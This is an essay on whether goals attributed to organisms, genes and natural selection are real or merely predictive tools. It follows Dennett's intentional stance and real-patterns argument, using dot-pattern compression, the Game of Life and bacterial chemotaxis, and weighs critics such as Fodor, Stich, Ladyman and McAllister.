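# Realism and instrumentalism about the goals of organisms, genes and natural selection

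## Dennett's three stances and the dispute over whether goals are real

Realists and instrumentalists about biological goals disagree about what, if anything, makes a sentence like "the apple tree wants to blossom in spring" true. People talk this way about nearly everything that lives. Zoologists write that a worker bee wants the queen's sons reared, geneticists write that a gene acts in its own interest, and many people write that natural selection designed the eye. A realist thinks such a sentence can be true or false of the thing itself, regardless of who observes it. An instrumentalist thinks the sentence is a tool for prediction, to be judged by how well it works, and that it states no further fact about the tree, the bee or the gene.

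The apple tree is an example from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave the debate most of its vocabulary. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) advises people who garden where spring storms come late to plant apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". Growers who follow this advice will probably do well. But the tree has no brain, and a plant physiologist can explain its behaviour without mentioning caution or conclusions. The buds stay dormant until they have been through enough cold and then enough warmth, and some varieties need more than others. If the word "wants" describes something real about the tree, it might be a pattern in when the tree blossoms, the history that gave it buds that wait, or some state inside the buds. Alternatively, saying that the tree "wants" something may only be useful to the grower.

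### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. One could trace the energy of each keystroke through every component until the computer prints its reply. This is the physical stance, in which one predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The method would work in principle, but it would take too long for anyone to finish. People mostly use it for breakdowns, where a single physical fact is enough to predict what will happen. For example, a computer that isn't plugged in won't reply.

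Someone who knows the program can instead follow its instructions and assume that every part does its job. This is the design stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it works as its designer, or natural selection, shaped it to work. It does not require knowing what the parts are made of. For example, almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without opening it to see whether it has a spring or a battery. Such predictions fail when a part breaks.

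By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their own designers to follow in this way. A human opponent could still predict a program's move by working out the best one, given the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate, and expecting the program to play it. This is the intentional stance, in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. (Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, as a belief may be about the weather. The term has little to do with doing things on purpose.) Such a prediction can fail even when nothing has broken, because the program may not be good enough to find the best move. Dennett called these predictions precarious, but gave the programmers credit for the fact that they came true often enough to be worth making.

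Ten years later Dennett set out the method step by step. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, these are the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The predictor works out in the same way which desires the thing ought to have, starting with basic ones such as survival, food and procreation, and then predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of its beliefs. Dennett had already given a simple illustration in 1971. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go for the cheese without knowing anything about mouse brains or this mouse's training.

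The recipe assumes that a mouse believes and wants what it ought to, and Dennett justified this assumption by appealing to natural selection. He argued that explorers who found creatures unlike anything on Earth could work out what feeds and what threatens them and begin attributing beliefs and desires at once, provided that selection had shaped the creatures. Dennett acknowledged that this reasoning is circular, because an observer infers desires from behaviour by assuming beliefs, and infers beliefs by assuming desires. Only the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour and the assumption of good design constrain these inferences.

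Predicting behavior from the intentional stance does not explain intelligence, and Dennett did not think it did. A theorist who calls an event in a brain a "signal" assumes that something intelligent reads it. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by finding a mechanism that does the reading without being intelligent itself. A successful prediction from the intentional stance therefore supports no particular account of the mechanism inside, since any mechanism that produced the reasonable act would have made the prediction come true.

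### From useful treatment to real pattern

In 1971, Dennett made only a modest claim about the chess computer. He considered adopting the intentional stance a pragmatic decision, neither right nor wrong in itself, and he counted a thing as an intentional system only relative to someone's attempt to predict it. He thought doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs were misplaced, because the predictions are the same if one says "information store" instead of "belief".

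In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) collects this and similar statements and asks what accepting them would mean giving up. He quotes Dennett's 1970s definition of an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can predict, and predict most efficiently, from the intentional stance, whether or not it really has beliefs. Dennett had imagined two robots that act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth has inner processes modelled on Mary's, while Sally runs on a quite different program. From the intentional stance, the three are indistinguishable. Stich also sees the definition's appeal. If the definition is accepted, no discovery about the brain could show that people lack beliefs, and neuroscience could not threaten the ordinary picture of people as responsible agents.

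Stich thought that Dennett had secured this safety too easily. Dennett had conceded that it would be upsetting to discover that some "people" are organic puppets under the remote control of Martians, but his definition gives no reason to be upset. The puppets behave as they always did, and the intentional stance predicts them equally well, so by the definition they still have all their beliefs and desires. If everyone would still refuse to call them believers, the ordinary notion of belief must involve something about where the behaviour comes from. Stich offered this more as a hunch than an argument, but it is a good hunch, and it would apply equally to a robot bee controlled by radio.

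His complaint about rationality matters more for biology. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives back two cents too little, people assume he is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is cheating or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An ideally rational agent cannot be bad at sums, so Dennett's method, taken strictly, rules out this ordinary explanation. Natural selection does not reliably produce ideal rationality either. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything resembling it will have many false beliefs about food, but may live longer as a result. Dennett allowed for this by starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as needed. That is workable, but the revisions have to come from watching the animal, and after enough of them the predictor has moved to the design stance, as Dennett himself had said in 1971.

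Stich also complained that Dennett's position kept shifting. Within a few pages of one paper, Dennett called everyday psychology instrumentalistic and then placed the ordinary notion of belief halfway between concrete things and abstractions. His position was in fact shifting. In *True Believers* he admitted that his earlier presentations had invited a reading on which a thing is a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, and he now discouraged that reading. People can choose whether to take up the intentional stance, he argued, but how well it would work if they did is a "perfectly objective" fact. He also denied that everything counts as a believer. A lectern does exactly what a rational agent would do if it wanted above all to stay where it is, but everyone already knew that it would stay, and anyone who credits it with that desire has merely made one up to fit.

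Dennett developed the case for objectivity in reply to an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians who knew enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords, particle by particle, without thinking of the broker as wanting anything. He asked whether the broker would still be a believer from their point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians, seeing only particles, would not see that very different sets of movements can all be the same order to buy. The broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have dialled with another finger or used other words, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same.

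This is mild realism, the view that goals and beliefs are real as patterns in behaviour, even if nothing inside the agent matches them. A real pattern, in Dennett's sense, is a regularity that lets the data be described more briefly than by listing every item. Dennett thought it beyond serious doubt that there is such a pattern in what people do. He treated it as a separate claim that a pattern of roughly the same shape in their brains produces the pattern in behaviour. He rather expected some version of this second claim to prove correct, but denied that it had to be.

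### Fodor's complaint, and the other positions

Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to defend the claim about brains, complained that Dennett wanted all the predictions and explanations that belief and desire provide without committing himself to inner states that carry the belief or the goal and cause the behaviour. Fodor accepted that commitment, and thought that the brain contains formulae in a "language of thought". The complaint has some force. Someone who explains that the mouse went right because it wanted the cheese seems to be naming a cause, and if there is no such want in the mouse, it is hard to see what the "because" means.

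Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, also considers why the predictions succeed. He presents Fodor as holding that an orderly process inside the head produces the behaviour, and that slips and errors blur it on the way out. Dennett thought this was one of several possible explanations. Selection for good design can also produce order out of many small parts, none of which contains the rule that the whole seems to follow. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing any statement of them.

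Dennett argued that anyone who finds a pattern of this kind has already found a causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean predicts the size of the crowd far better than its colour or lettering does. This answers the charge that patterns cause nothing, but it does not fully answer Fodor, who would ask what inside the passers-by the sign acts on.

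The same paper ranks five philosophers from most to least realist. Fodor, the strongest realist, holds that a belief or goal is real only if an inner state carries it and causes the behaviour. Donald Davidson thinks beliefs are real, but that attributing one is more like taking a measurement than finding an object, and that two good interpretations of the same person differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. Dennett is less of a realist. He thinks two interpretations could both predict a person well over the long run and still disagree about what the person will do on a particular occasion, with no deeper fact to settle which of them described the person's real beliefs. Richard Rorty thinks the pattern exists only for the people who see it. Paul Churchland denies that there are beliefs at all. He admires the predictive power of everyday psychology but expects neuroscience to find a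 pattern so much better that people will give up the old one.

Dennett replied to Rorty that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them. He left the question of whether his own view was instrumentalism or realism to anyone who still found those labels helpful.

### Functions, goals and two kinds of "why"

These philosophers were arguing mainly about people. Applying their arguments to trees, bees and genes requires some terms from biology. A gene is an inherited stretch of DNA that affects some trait, and alleles are alternative versions of one gene. An organism's fitness is roughly its expected number of surviving offspring. Natural selection occurs when an allele becomes more common because its effects on its carriers lead them to leave more offspring than the carriers of another allele. An adaptation is a trait that is present because of natural selection.

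Biologists also say that traits have functions, and it is easy to confuse functions with goals. Here, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) gives the standard example of an effect that such a definition must exclude: noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for. The definition also allows for malfunction, since a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping. Some philosophers, following Robert Cummins, instead define a part's function by what it now contributes to the capacities of the whole, so for them the bad heart lacks the function.

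A function belongs to a trait, while people usually attribute a goal to the whole organism. Dormancy in an apple bud may well have the function of protecting blossom from frost, but "wants to blossom in spring" is said of the tree. The philosopher Samir Okasha allows the step from functions to goals only where an organism's traits evolved to serve one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. Some goals also have no such function behind them, as when one of Stich's characters spends his holiday in the Nevada desert, although he dislikes the heat, because he wants a certain spider for his collection.

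The word "why" causes a similar confusion. A proximate explanation tells what inside an organism produces a behaviour now, and an ultimate explanation tells why the behaviour evolved. The proximate explanation of why the tree waits to blossom is that its buds have not yet had enough warmth. The ultimate explanation is that trees whose buds opened in every January thaw lost their blossom and left fewer seeds. Both can be true, and neither can replace the other. Dennett makes the point about people: the explanation that evolution designed them to be rational is true and brief, but "strikingly uninformative" about how the machinery works. So evidence that late blossoming evolved as a protection against frost is not evidence that anything in the tree represents frost.

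### Four questions for any attributed goal

Four questions bring out what divides the positions, whether the case is an apple tree, a gene or a computer program.

Predicting behavior from a goal can take less effort than working through the details. It saves the apple grower a little effort and the chess player an enormous amount.

The case for attributing a goal is weaker if an equally short description that mentions no goal works as well. For the apple tree, "blossoms after so much cold and then so much warmth" is about as short as "wants to blossom in spring", and it is more accurate, because after a very mild winter many apple trees flower late and unevenly even though spring has come. It can be harder to find such a description for animals. Dennett imagined a mouse trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If the mouse had learned a set of movements, it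 should jab at the air when the bar is moved an inch further away, and nobody expects that.

One could reply that the mouse has learned to make the bar go down, which is an effect. Dennett answers with the example of a person who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If this person is shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, a rule about actual lengths predicts that the illusion will have no influence. But people press under the line that *looks* longer. A goal-free description would have to account for this, and it may then no longer be short.

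The问题 of determinacy is whether anything settles which goal the tree has. In an ordinary year the tree behaves just as it would if it wanted to blossom in spring, escape frost, flower when the bees are flying, or leave descendants. An observer would have to find circumstances in which these goals would lead to different behaviour, or some fact about the tree's history or workings that favours one of them.

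The last question, inner basis, is whether an inner state represents the goal and produces the behaviour. This is the one question that prediction from the intentional stance leaves open. Something in an apple bud does record the cold the bud has been through. It is debatable whether this record represents anything, but if it does, it represents the past cold rather than the future blossoming.

An instrumentalist asks only whether attributing goals to a system helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett asks this too, but if it does help, he concludes that the behaviour has a real pattern, which is there whoever observes it. It is less clear how far he can ignore rival explanations that don't mention goals. He excluded the lectern because nobody learns anything new about it by taking the intentional stance, yet he included the thermostat, which any engineer understands perfectly well without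 supposing that it wants a warm room. He does not need a full answer to the question of exactly which goal a system has, since in his view there is sometimes no fact of the matter, and he does not require the goal to have a basis inside the system.

Stricter realists want more than a gain in prediction. Some may accept a goal as real only if no explanation without goals does as well, others only if something determines which goal it is. According to Dennett's (1988) review of his work, Fodor holds that beliefs and desires must be real inner states, with definite content, that help cause what people do. Churchland's test is the comparison with rival explanations, particularly one that neuroscience has yet to deliver.

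## What makes a pattern real, shown in dot patterns and the Game of Life

Mild realism depends on the claim that a pattern can exist whether or not anybody notices it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to make this claim precise, starting with simple pictures that nobody would have a stake in. He printed six frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along every row, which makes five black bars, while random noise switched some dots to the other colour. The bars are almost perfect in the cleanest frame. In the noisiest, readers can't see any bars and have to rely on Dennett's account of how the frame was made.

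### The price of describing 900 dots

Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend, exactly, in as few bits as possible. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) One method, the "bit map", is to go through the dots in order and send one bit for each, which takes 900 bits for any frame. Another is to send the word "bars" and then a list of the dots that don't fit the bars.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing shorter than its bit map, the full bit-by-bit record, can reproduce it. Dennett reversed this definition, saying that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

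He gives no totals for his frames, but they are easy to work out. The obvious way to list the exceptions is by position, and it takes ten bits to pick out one dot among 900. If noise has switched 1% of the dots, there will be about nine exceptions, which cost 90 bits. At 25% there will be about 225, and the list runs to 2,250 bits, far worse than the bit map. A cleverer method numbers every possible set of exceptions and sends only the number of the right set. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine dots out of 900, and a number of that size takes about 70 binary digits. In general, if noise switches each dot with probability *p*, the cheapest code for the exceptions needs on average

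H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits per dot. For *p* = 0.01 this comes to 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, and 900 dots cost a little over 70. For *p* = 0.25 it is 0.5 + 0.311, or 0.811 bits, and 900 dots cost 730. For *p* = 0.5 it is exactly one bit per dot.

| Dots switched | Exceptions expected | Bits to list their positions | Bits in the cheapest code |
|---|---|---|---|
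| 1% | 9 | 90 | about 70 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | about 420 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | about 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Describing the bars adds a little to the length. At 25% noise, listing the exceptions still saves about 170 bits over the bit map, which is enough to cover that addition. At 50% it saves nothing, so "bars plus exceptions" is slightly longer than the bit map. By this test the noisiest frame does not contain the bars, although the program put them there. Dennett accepted the result because he thought an "indiscernible pattern" was close to a contradiction in terms.

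When statisticians choose between rival models of their data, they add the same two lengths, that of the model and that of its exceptions, and prefer the model with the smallest total. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, connects this rule with Dennett's test. Dennett's test is more lenient, because any description shorter than the bit map passes, even if a still shorter one exists.

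Dennett held that a description has to belong to a system that could describe any frame. This rules out the trick of agreeing to call the noisiest frame "F" and then sending a single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and a system with a name for each of them needs names up to 900 bits long.

He also pointed out that the look of the data matters a lot to human beings but little to the test. If someone writes one of the frames in hexadecimal, each symbol stands for four dots, so the alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots don't line up with the symbols, and the bars look like gibberish. The frame still has a short description. An observer's eyes, training and interests determine which patterns they pick up, and creatures with other senses might pick up ones that people miss.

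### From cells to chess moves

Dots on a page are static, so Dennett moved on to the Game of Life, a toy universe invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. Space is a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in ticks. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise, it will be off.

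Three cells in a row show how the rule works. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells just above and just below the middle one each have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

One group of five cells, called a glider, changes shape and after four ticks returns to its original shape, one cell further along the diagonal. After eight ticks it shares no cell with the glider it started as. The cells themselves never move, yet it is very hard to describe the screen without saying that something has moved across it. Other patterns, called "eaters", can destroy an approaching glider in four ticks and then regain their own shape.

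At the level of cells, one rule governs everything and nothing is hidden, so anyone with enough patience can predict each tick perfectly. Describing the pattern in terms of gliders and eaters saves most of this work, but the predictions need qualifiers such as "usually" or "provided nothing gets in the way", because stray debris can wreck a glider. These objects are still reliable enough to build with. In principle, streams of gliders can serve as the tape of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess. The science writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be three kilometres across, and from far enough away to see it whole, it would look like a faint galaxy.

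A person who suspects that this glow is a computer can follow symbols and machine states instead of gliders, but the predictions will fail if debris breaks the machine before the game is over. A person who also suspects that it is playing chess can ignore the program and look for White's best move. This prediction can also fail because of the program's own weaknesses, but it takes far less calculation. Dennett compares working out one good chess move in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction is also much less exact. He reckons that the intentional stance usually rules out only about nine in ten of the legal moves, which leaves about three in a position with thirty.

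Attributing a goal to the chess machine therefore brings a huge gain. A rival way to predict its moves is to run a copy of the program on an ordinary computer. The copy would predict every move exactly, and the program is tiny compared with the galaxy of cells. But the program includes a rule for scoring positions, which one could fairly call a statement of the machine's goal. The rule would also help to settle which goal the machine has, because "wants checkmate" and "wants a high score" lead to different moves when the program takes a queen and misses a mate that lies further ahead than it searched. An investigator could also look for an inner basis for the goal by finding the gliders that carry the score, altering them, and seeing whether the move changes. This is far harder to do in most living things.

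In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman warns against relying too heavily on the Game of Life. Its cells do not push or pull on one another. The computer running the simulation causes every change, so gliders and eaters are not genuine causes. Real organisms, by contrast, survive by exploiting physics and chemistry. The warning is fair. The Game of Life shows that higher-level descriptions can be objectively shorter and still predict, but it cannot show that what they describe has causal powers.

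Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs, prefers the level of the cells because every step up loses information. Champagne (2013) discusses this argument in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*. A full inventory of the particles in a house would let someone work out who is sitting in which room, but nobody can recover the inventory from "she is sitting in the kitchen". If the aim is a complete account, noise means that the account has left something out. Champagne replies that no science meets this standard. Astronomers, for example, use Newton's laws, which compress the positions of the planets and leave a great deal out, rather than a record of every position of every planet.

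### Jones, Brown and Ella

More than one pattern can describe the same data more efficiently than a bit map. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a long series. Jones sees bars and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown finds some order in that noise and bets on a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bars are a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if they were an illusion, and that he is getting rich with far less calculation than Brown.

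Brown can partly answer Jones by adding up description lengths. If Jones's noise rate is 25%, his exceptions take about 730 bits to list for every 900 dots, while Brown's take about 260. Brown's description of a 900-dot frame is therefore shorter as long as his pattern takes no more than about 470 extra bits to state than the bars do. His advantage grows on a longer series, because he states the pattern only once. But description length doesn't include the time it takes to calculate a prediction, which was Jones's point. Even if Brown's description is shorter, the bars are still a real pattern, because they too give a shorter description than the bit map.

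Dennett then imagined Brown and Jones interpreting a woman called Ella. The pattern now consists of her beliefs and desires, such as her conviction that she should get her queen out early. Their accounts agree in outline, and both predict her behavior well over the years. But Brown's account predicts that Ella will kill herself, while Jones's predicts that she will not.

Even if she does, Dennett argued, this need not show that Brown was right about her mind all along. Jones can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Each wins some of the bets on which they disagree, and if there is no pattern in who wins which bets, neither can use the results to improve his account.

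Dennett agreed that, in the last moments at least, something in Ella's brain must have favoured Brown's prediction, and he allowed that a sufficiently detailed study might have predicted the act much earlier. But whoever made that study would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. They would have learned what Ella was about to do, not which of two good summaries of her beliefs and desires was the true one. Dennett still rejected some interpretations, such as the claim that Ella pulled the trigger because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

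Dennett argued that such a tie is possible, but he described no actual pair of interpretations that stayed tied for a lifetime, and he granted that in many cases one would prove better. Ties may well be rare with people, who do and say so many different things. They should be more common among creatures that do less, because there is less behaviour to distinguish the rival interpretations.

The example also shows what Dennett thought was wrong with Davidson's comparison to Fahrenheit and Celsius. The choice of temperature scale makes no difference to a bet on whether a pond will freeze, but Jones and Brown make different bets about something that matters. Dennett thought that in such a case the choice between the two patterns is up to the observer.

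Fodor would look for the answer in Ella's head, where he thinks her beliefs are written down. Dennett replied with another set of frames. He scattered black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced columns and more thinly to either side, so that the first frame showed five blurs. A simple program then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave all three the colour that most of them already had. The edges sharpened and bars appeared, though no step contained a rule for printing bars. A careful observer can tell these frames from the earlier ones because some edges fall a dot too far to the left or right, but for many purposes it is still sensible to call both patterns "bars".

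Dennett and Churchland suspected that the sharp edges of beliefs arise in a similar way, when people have to put what is going on in their brains into separate words. Dennett claimed to have shown that sharp edges in behaviour do not prove that there are sharp edges in the brain, but he did not claim to have refuted Fodor. His argument about Ella still assumes that Fodor is wrong. If her brain does contain a list of distinct beliefs, one of the two interpreters may have misread it.

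### Why Dennett refused both labels

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and in 1988 two philosophers objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, and that Dennett obviously wanted beliefs to be more than that. Fred Dretske thought centres of gravity were perfectly real. Dennett replied by separating a metaphysical question from a scientific one. The metaphysical question is whether abstract points exist at all, and the answer is the same for a centre of gravity as for "Dennett's lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. The scientific question is whether a particular abstraction is useful, and the lost sock center is much less useful than a centre of gravity. Dennett cared about the scientific question, and thought his answer to it was clearer than the label "realism"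 or "instrumentalism".

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues that it is hard to be an instrumentalist about some higher-level things without becoming one about nearly everything. A small sealed box of water can be described as about 10²⁴ atoms moving in empty space or as a continuous fluid. The fluid does not appear in the description of the atoms. If that makes the fluid a mere manner of speaking, then atoms are one too, because physicists have deeper theories in which atoms do not appear, and even the deepest theory they have tested is an approximation to something they do not yet know. An instrumentalist about everything above the bottom level would therefore have to disbelieve in every object that a tested theory has described, and in scientists as well. Wallace prefers to count a higher-level thing as real if the theories that include it explain and predict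 well.

This is a strong argument against anyone who rejects goals merely because they are not fundamental, but it is weaker against an instrumentalist who accepts some non-fundamental things and not others. Wallace points out that physicists have largely derived the behaviour of fluids from that of atoms, while only suggestive fragments of such a derivation exist so far for cognition. Such an instrumentalist can therefore believe in fluids and still reserve judgement about beliefs and desires.

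### Patterns that nobody can do without

Dennett's test is easy to pass, and some philosophers who admire it think it is too easy. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross added two requirements. A real pattern must support predictions about cases nobody has observed yet, and it must be indispensable, meaning that a description of the data without it would be incomplete.

In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez identify a flaw in Ladyman and Ross's definition of a real pattern, which excludes a pattern only when something simpler can reproduce all the data. They take three random strings of 200 megabytes each, join them into a block, and write the block out twice. The block is a pattern in the data. So is the first string alone, for a researcher who has noticed only that it occurs twice. They then pad the first string with 200 megabytes of unrelated noise.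 The padded string still carries information about the data, and nothing shorter than its 400 megabytes can reproduce all the data, because that takes at least 600. The definition therefore admits the padded string as a real pattern, even though half of it is unrelated to the data.

Their repair is to ask what a pattern adds to its rivals. Let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern P, and K(D|P) the length of the shortest program that produces the data D for someone who already has P. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is some P such that

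K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

In words, P is simpler than Q, and anyone who has P gains nothing from also having Q. The padded string now fails, because the unpadded string is simpler and the noise adds nothing.

This is a precise version of the question about rivals. "Wants to blossom in spring" is dispensable if a simpler rule about cold and warmth already gives the grower everything that describing the plant this way does. But the repaired test does not decide between Jones and Brown. Brown's pattern adds something to the bars but is also more complicated than they are, so neither can replace the other.

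Dennett's best reply to Ladyman and Ross is that their rule is good for keeping an inventory short, but a redundant pattern still exists, and people can win money by betting on it. Suñé and Martínez themselves leave open whether a pattern must be indispensable to be real or need only compress the data. In practice, indispensability is also harder to establish than compression, since passing Dennett's test takes only one description shorter than the bit map. As Gładziejewski notes, no computer can calculate the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary string, so there is no general way to show that no simpler rival exists. When a biologist calls talk of goals indispensable, the claim can therefore cover only the alternatives people have thought of so far.

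### How much reading-in a pattern needs

The chess machine raises another worry. To see chess moves in its huge array of cells, an observer needs a key that pairs arrangements of cells with moves. With a strange enough key, the observer could find a grandmaster's game even in debris drifting across the grid.

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns* (2021), proposed measuring the key, the program that translates a physical system's states into a pattern. The shorter the program can be, the more the system really has the pattern. A summary by the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was working, uses a dead salmon to illustrate the danger of seeing patterns that aren't there. As a warning to their colleagues, researchers put the fish in a brain scanner and obtained a signal that seemed to show it taking the perspective of others. The salmon suits Dennett's test at least as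 well as Millhouse's, because a scanner measures thousands of points, a few light up by chance, and anyone who bet on the same points lighting up in the next scan would lose.

A better case for Millhouse is a pair of chess programs that always choose the same moves but by different methods. The moves alone cannot show which program a machine is running. But a short key can match the machine's inner states to the steps of the program it actually runs, while a key matching them to the other program would have to be long and contrived. Millhouse can therefore say that the machine is really running one program rather than the other. This is a stronger realism than Dennett's and comes closer to what Fodor wanted.

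As far as behaviour is concerned, Dennett can answer that his account already counts the length of the key, because he requires a description to belong to a general system. A key that translates debris into a grandmaster's game has to list the moves one by one, so it is about as long as the game and saves nothing. A genuine chess key is short and also works for games that nobody has seen yet.

Both philosophers face the question of which language the programs are written in, since a description may be short in one language and long in another. Suñé and Martínez give the standard answer, that changing the programming language alters all these lengths by no more than a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a large body of data, but it might for 900 dots.

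### If any pattern is real, are all of them?

McAllister (2026) makes the most radical criticism in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, and thinks that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones and that anyone who accepts some patterns as real must accept them all. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level. The sea surface is about twenty kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed. It is also 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Someone who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise, but each has its causes.

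McAllister generalises from this that every pattern in a set of data is evidence of something in the world. Any data can be written as the sum of any pattern and a remainder, and since the world caused all of the data, it must have caused both parts. He argues that successful prediction can't single out some patterns as the real ones, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them, only with more noise, and any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. Nor can how concisely a pattern describes the data, because that depends on what else is affecting them. An experimenter could change those other causes so that a real pattern compresses the data worse than a bogus one does.

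The argument is weakest where it moves from "the world caused the data" to "the world caused every part of the description." A man with five pounds in his pocket has, arithmetically, a thousand pounds minus 995, but only the five pounds need explaining. One can likewise describe a clean frame of bars as an unrelated random frame plus corrections, but the two frames will differ at about half of the dots. The corrections then take 900 bits, and the random frame takes another 900. Dennett's test excludes the random frame without any arbitrary limit on noise, because the point at which a description stops saving bits is not set by convention.

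McAllister is right that compression is an unreliable guide to causes, as Dennett's own frames show. In the noisiest frame a program printed bars but left no pattern, while the blurred columns turned into bars without any rule for printing bars. Identifying causes therefore takes more than a test for patterns. Ladyman suggests looking for agreement between independent kinds of measurement, which is what leads scientists to commit themselves to an object. Physicists and chemists, for example, came to accept atoms once different methods of counting them gave the same result. The Game of Life offers only one kind of data, but a biologist who attributes a goal to an animal can compare its behaviour with its nervous system and its evolutionary history.

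Andersen, in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, worries less about bogus patterns. Andersen defines a pattern as anything that one can check for, given some conditions for recognising it and some tolerance for error. On this view, compression is only a good sign that a pattern is present. Critics complain that "every third car to pass this junction" would then be a pattern. Andersen agrees, but says that scientific practice, not the definition, should sort the patterns worth using from the rest.

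That is a reasonable policy for the sciences as a whole, but it makes it much less interesting to call a goal a real pattern. The lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is would qualify too, since anyone can check that the lectern has not moved. A realist who wants to claim more for a bee than for a lectern has to show that attributing a goal to the bee makes its behaviour easier to predict, and that no simpler description predicts it as well.

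## Goals as inner causes in a bacterium, a rat and a spider

When *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium of the human gut, swims towards sugar, we naturally say it is looking for food. As a proximate explanation, this implies that something in the cell is about food and makes the bacterium swim as it does. Biologists understand this behaviour about as well as they understand any, so we can compare the supposed goal with the mechanism.

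### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" of about a second. When some flagella briefly reverse, the bundle falls apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. The cell cannot steer, and it gets closer to food only because it tumbles later when conditions are improving. Runs that happen to lead towards food therefore last longer than runs that lead away.

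Conditions are improving if there is more of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, than there was a few seconds ago, so the cell needs a record of the past. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Krembel, Colin and Sourjik, 2015) describes how it keeps one. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme called CheA. While CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then makes the motors reverse. When an attractant binds to a receptor, it shuts CheA down, so the cell tumbles less often.

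Two slower enzymes then undo this effect. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptor, and CheB removes them. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more it activates CheA. The correction takes seconds after a weak stimulus and minutes after a strong one, so the number of methyl groups lags behind the concentration. CheA's activity therefore depends on the difference between the current concentration and the earlier one reflected in the number of methyl groups.

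If the concentration stops rising, the tags catch up and the cell goes back to tumbling at its old rate, whether the concentration is low or high. Unlike a thermostat, which is set to a temperature, this machinery doesn't specify a concentration for the cell to reach.

Krembel and colleagues tested the tags by making all 16 versions of a receptor with four places for a tag, each place either working or blocked. They let an attractant spread through soft agar and measured how far the colonies grew in each direction. Cells with all four places working spread about twice as far up the gradient as down it, while cells with none working spread equally far both ways. The tags are therefore an inner cause of the climbing, which is part of what Fodor asks for. But if they stand for anything, they stand for the concentration a few seconds ago, not for food or anything else the cell has yet to reach.

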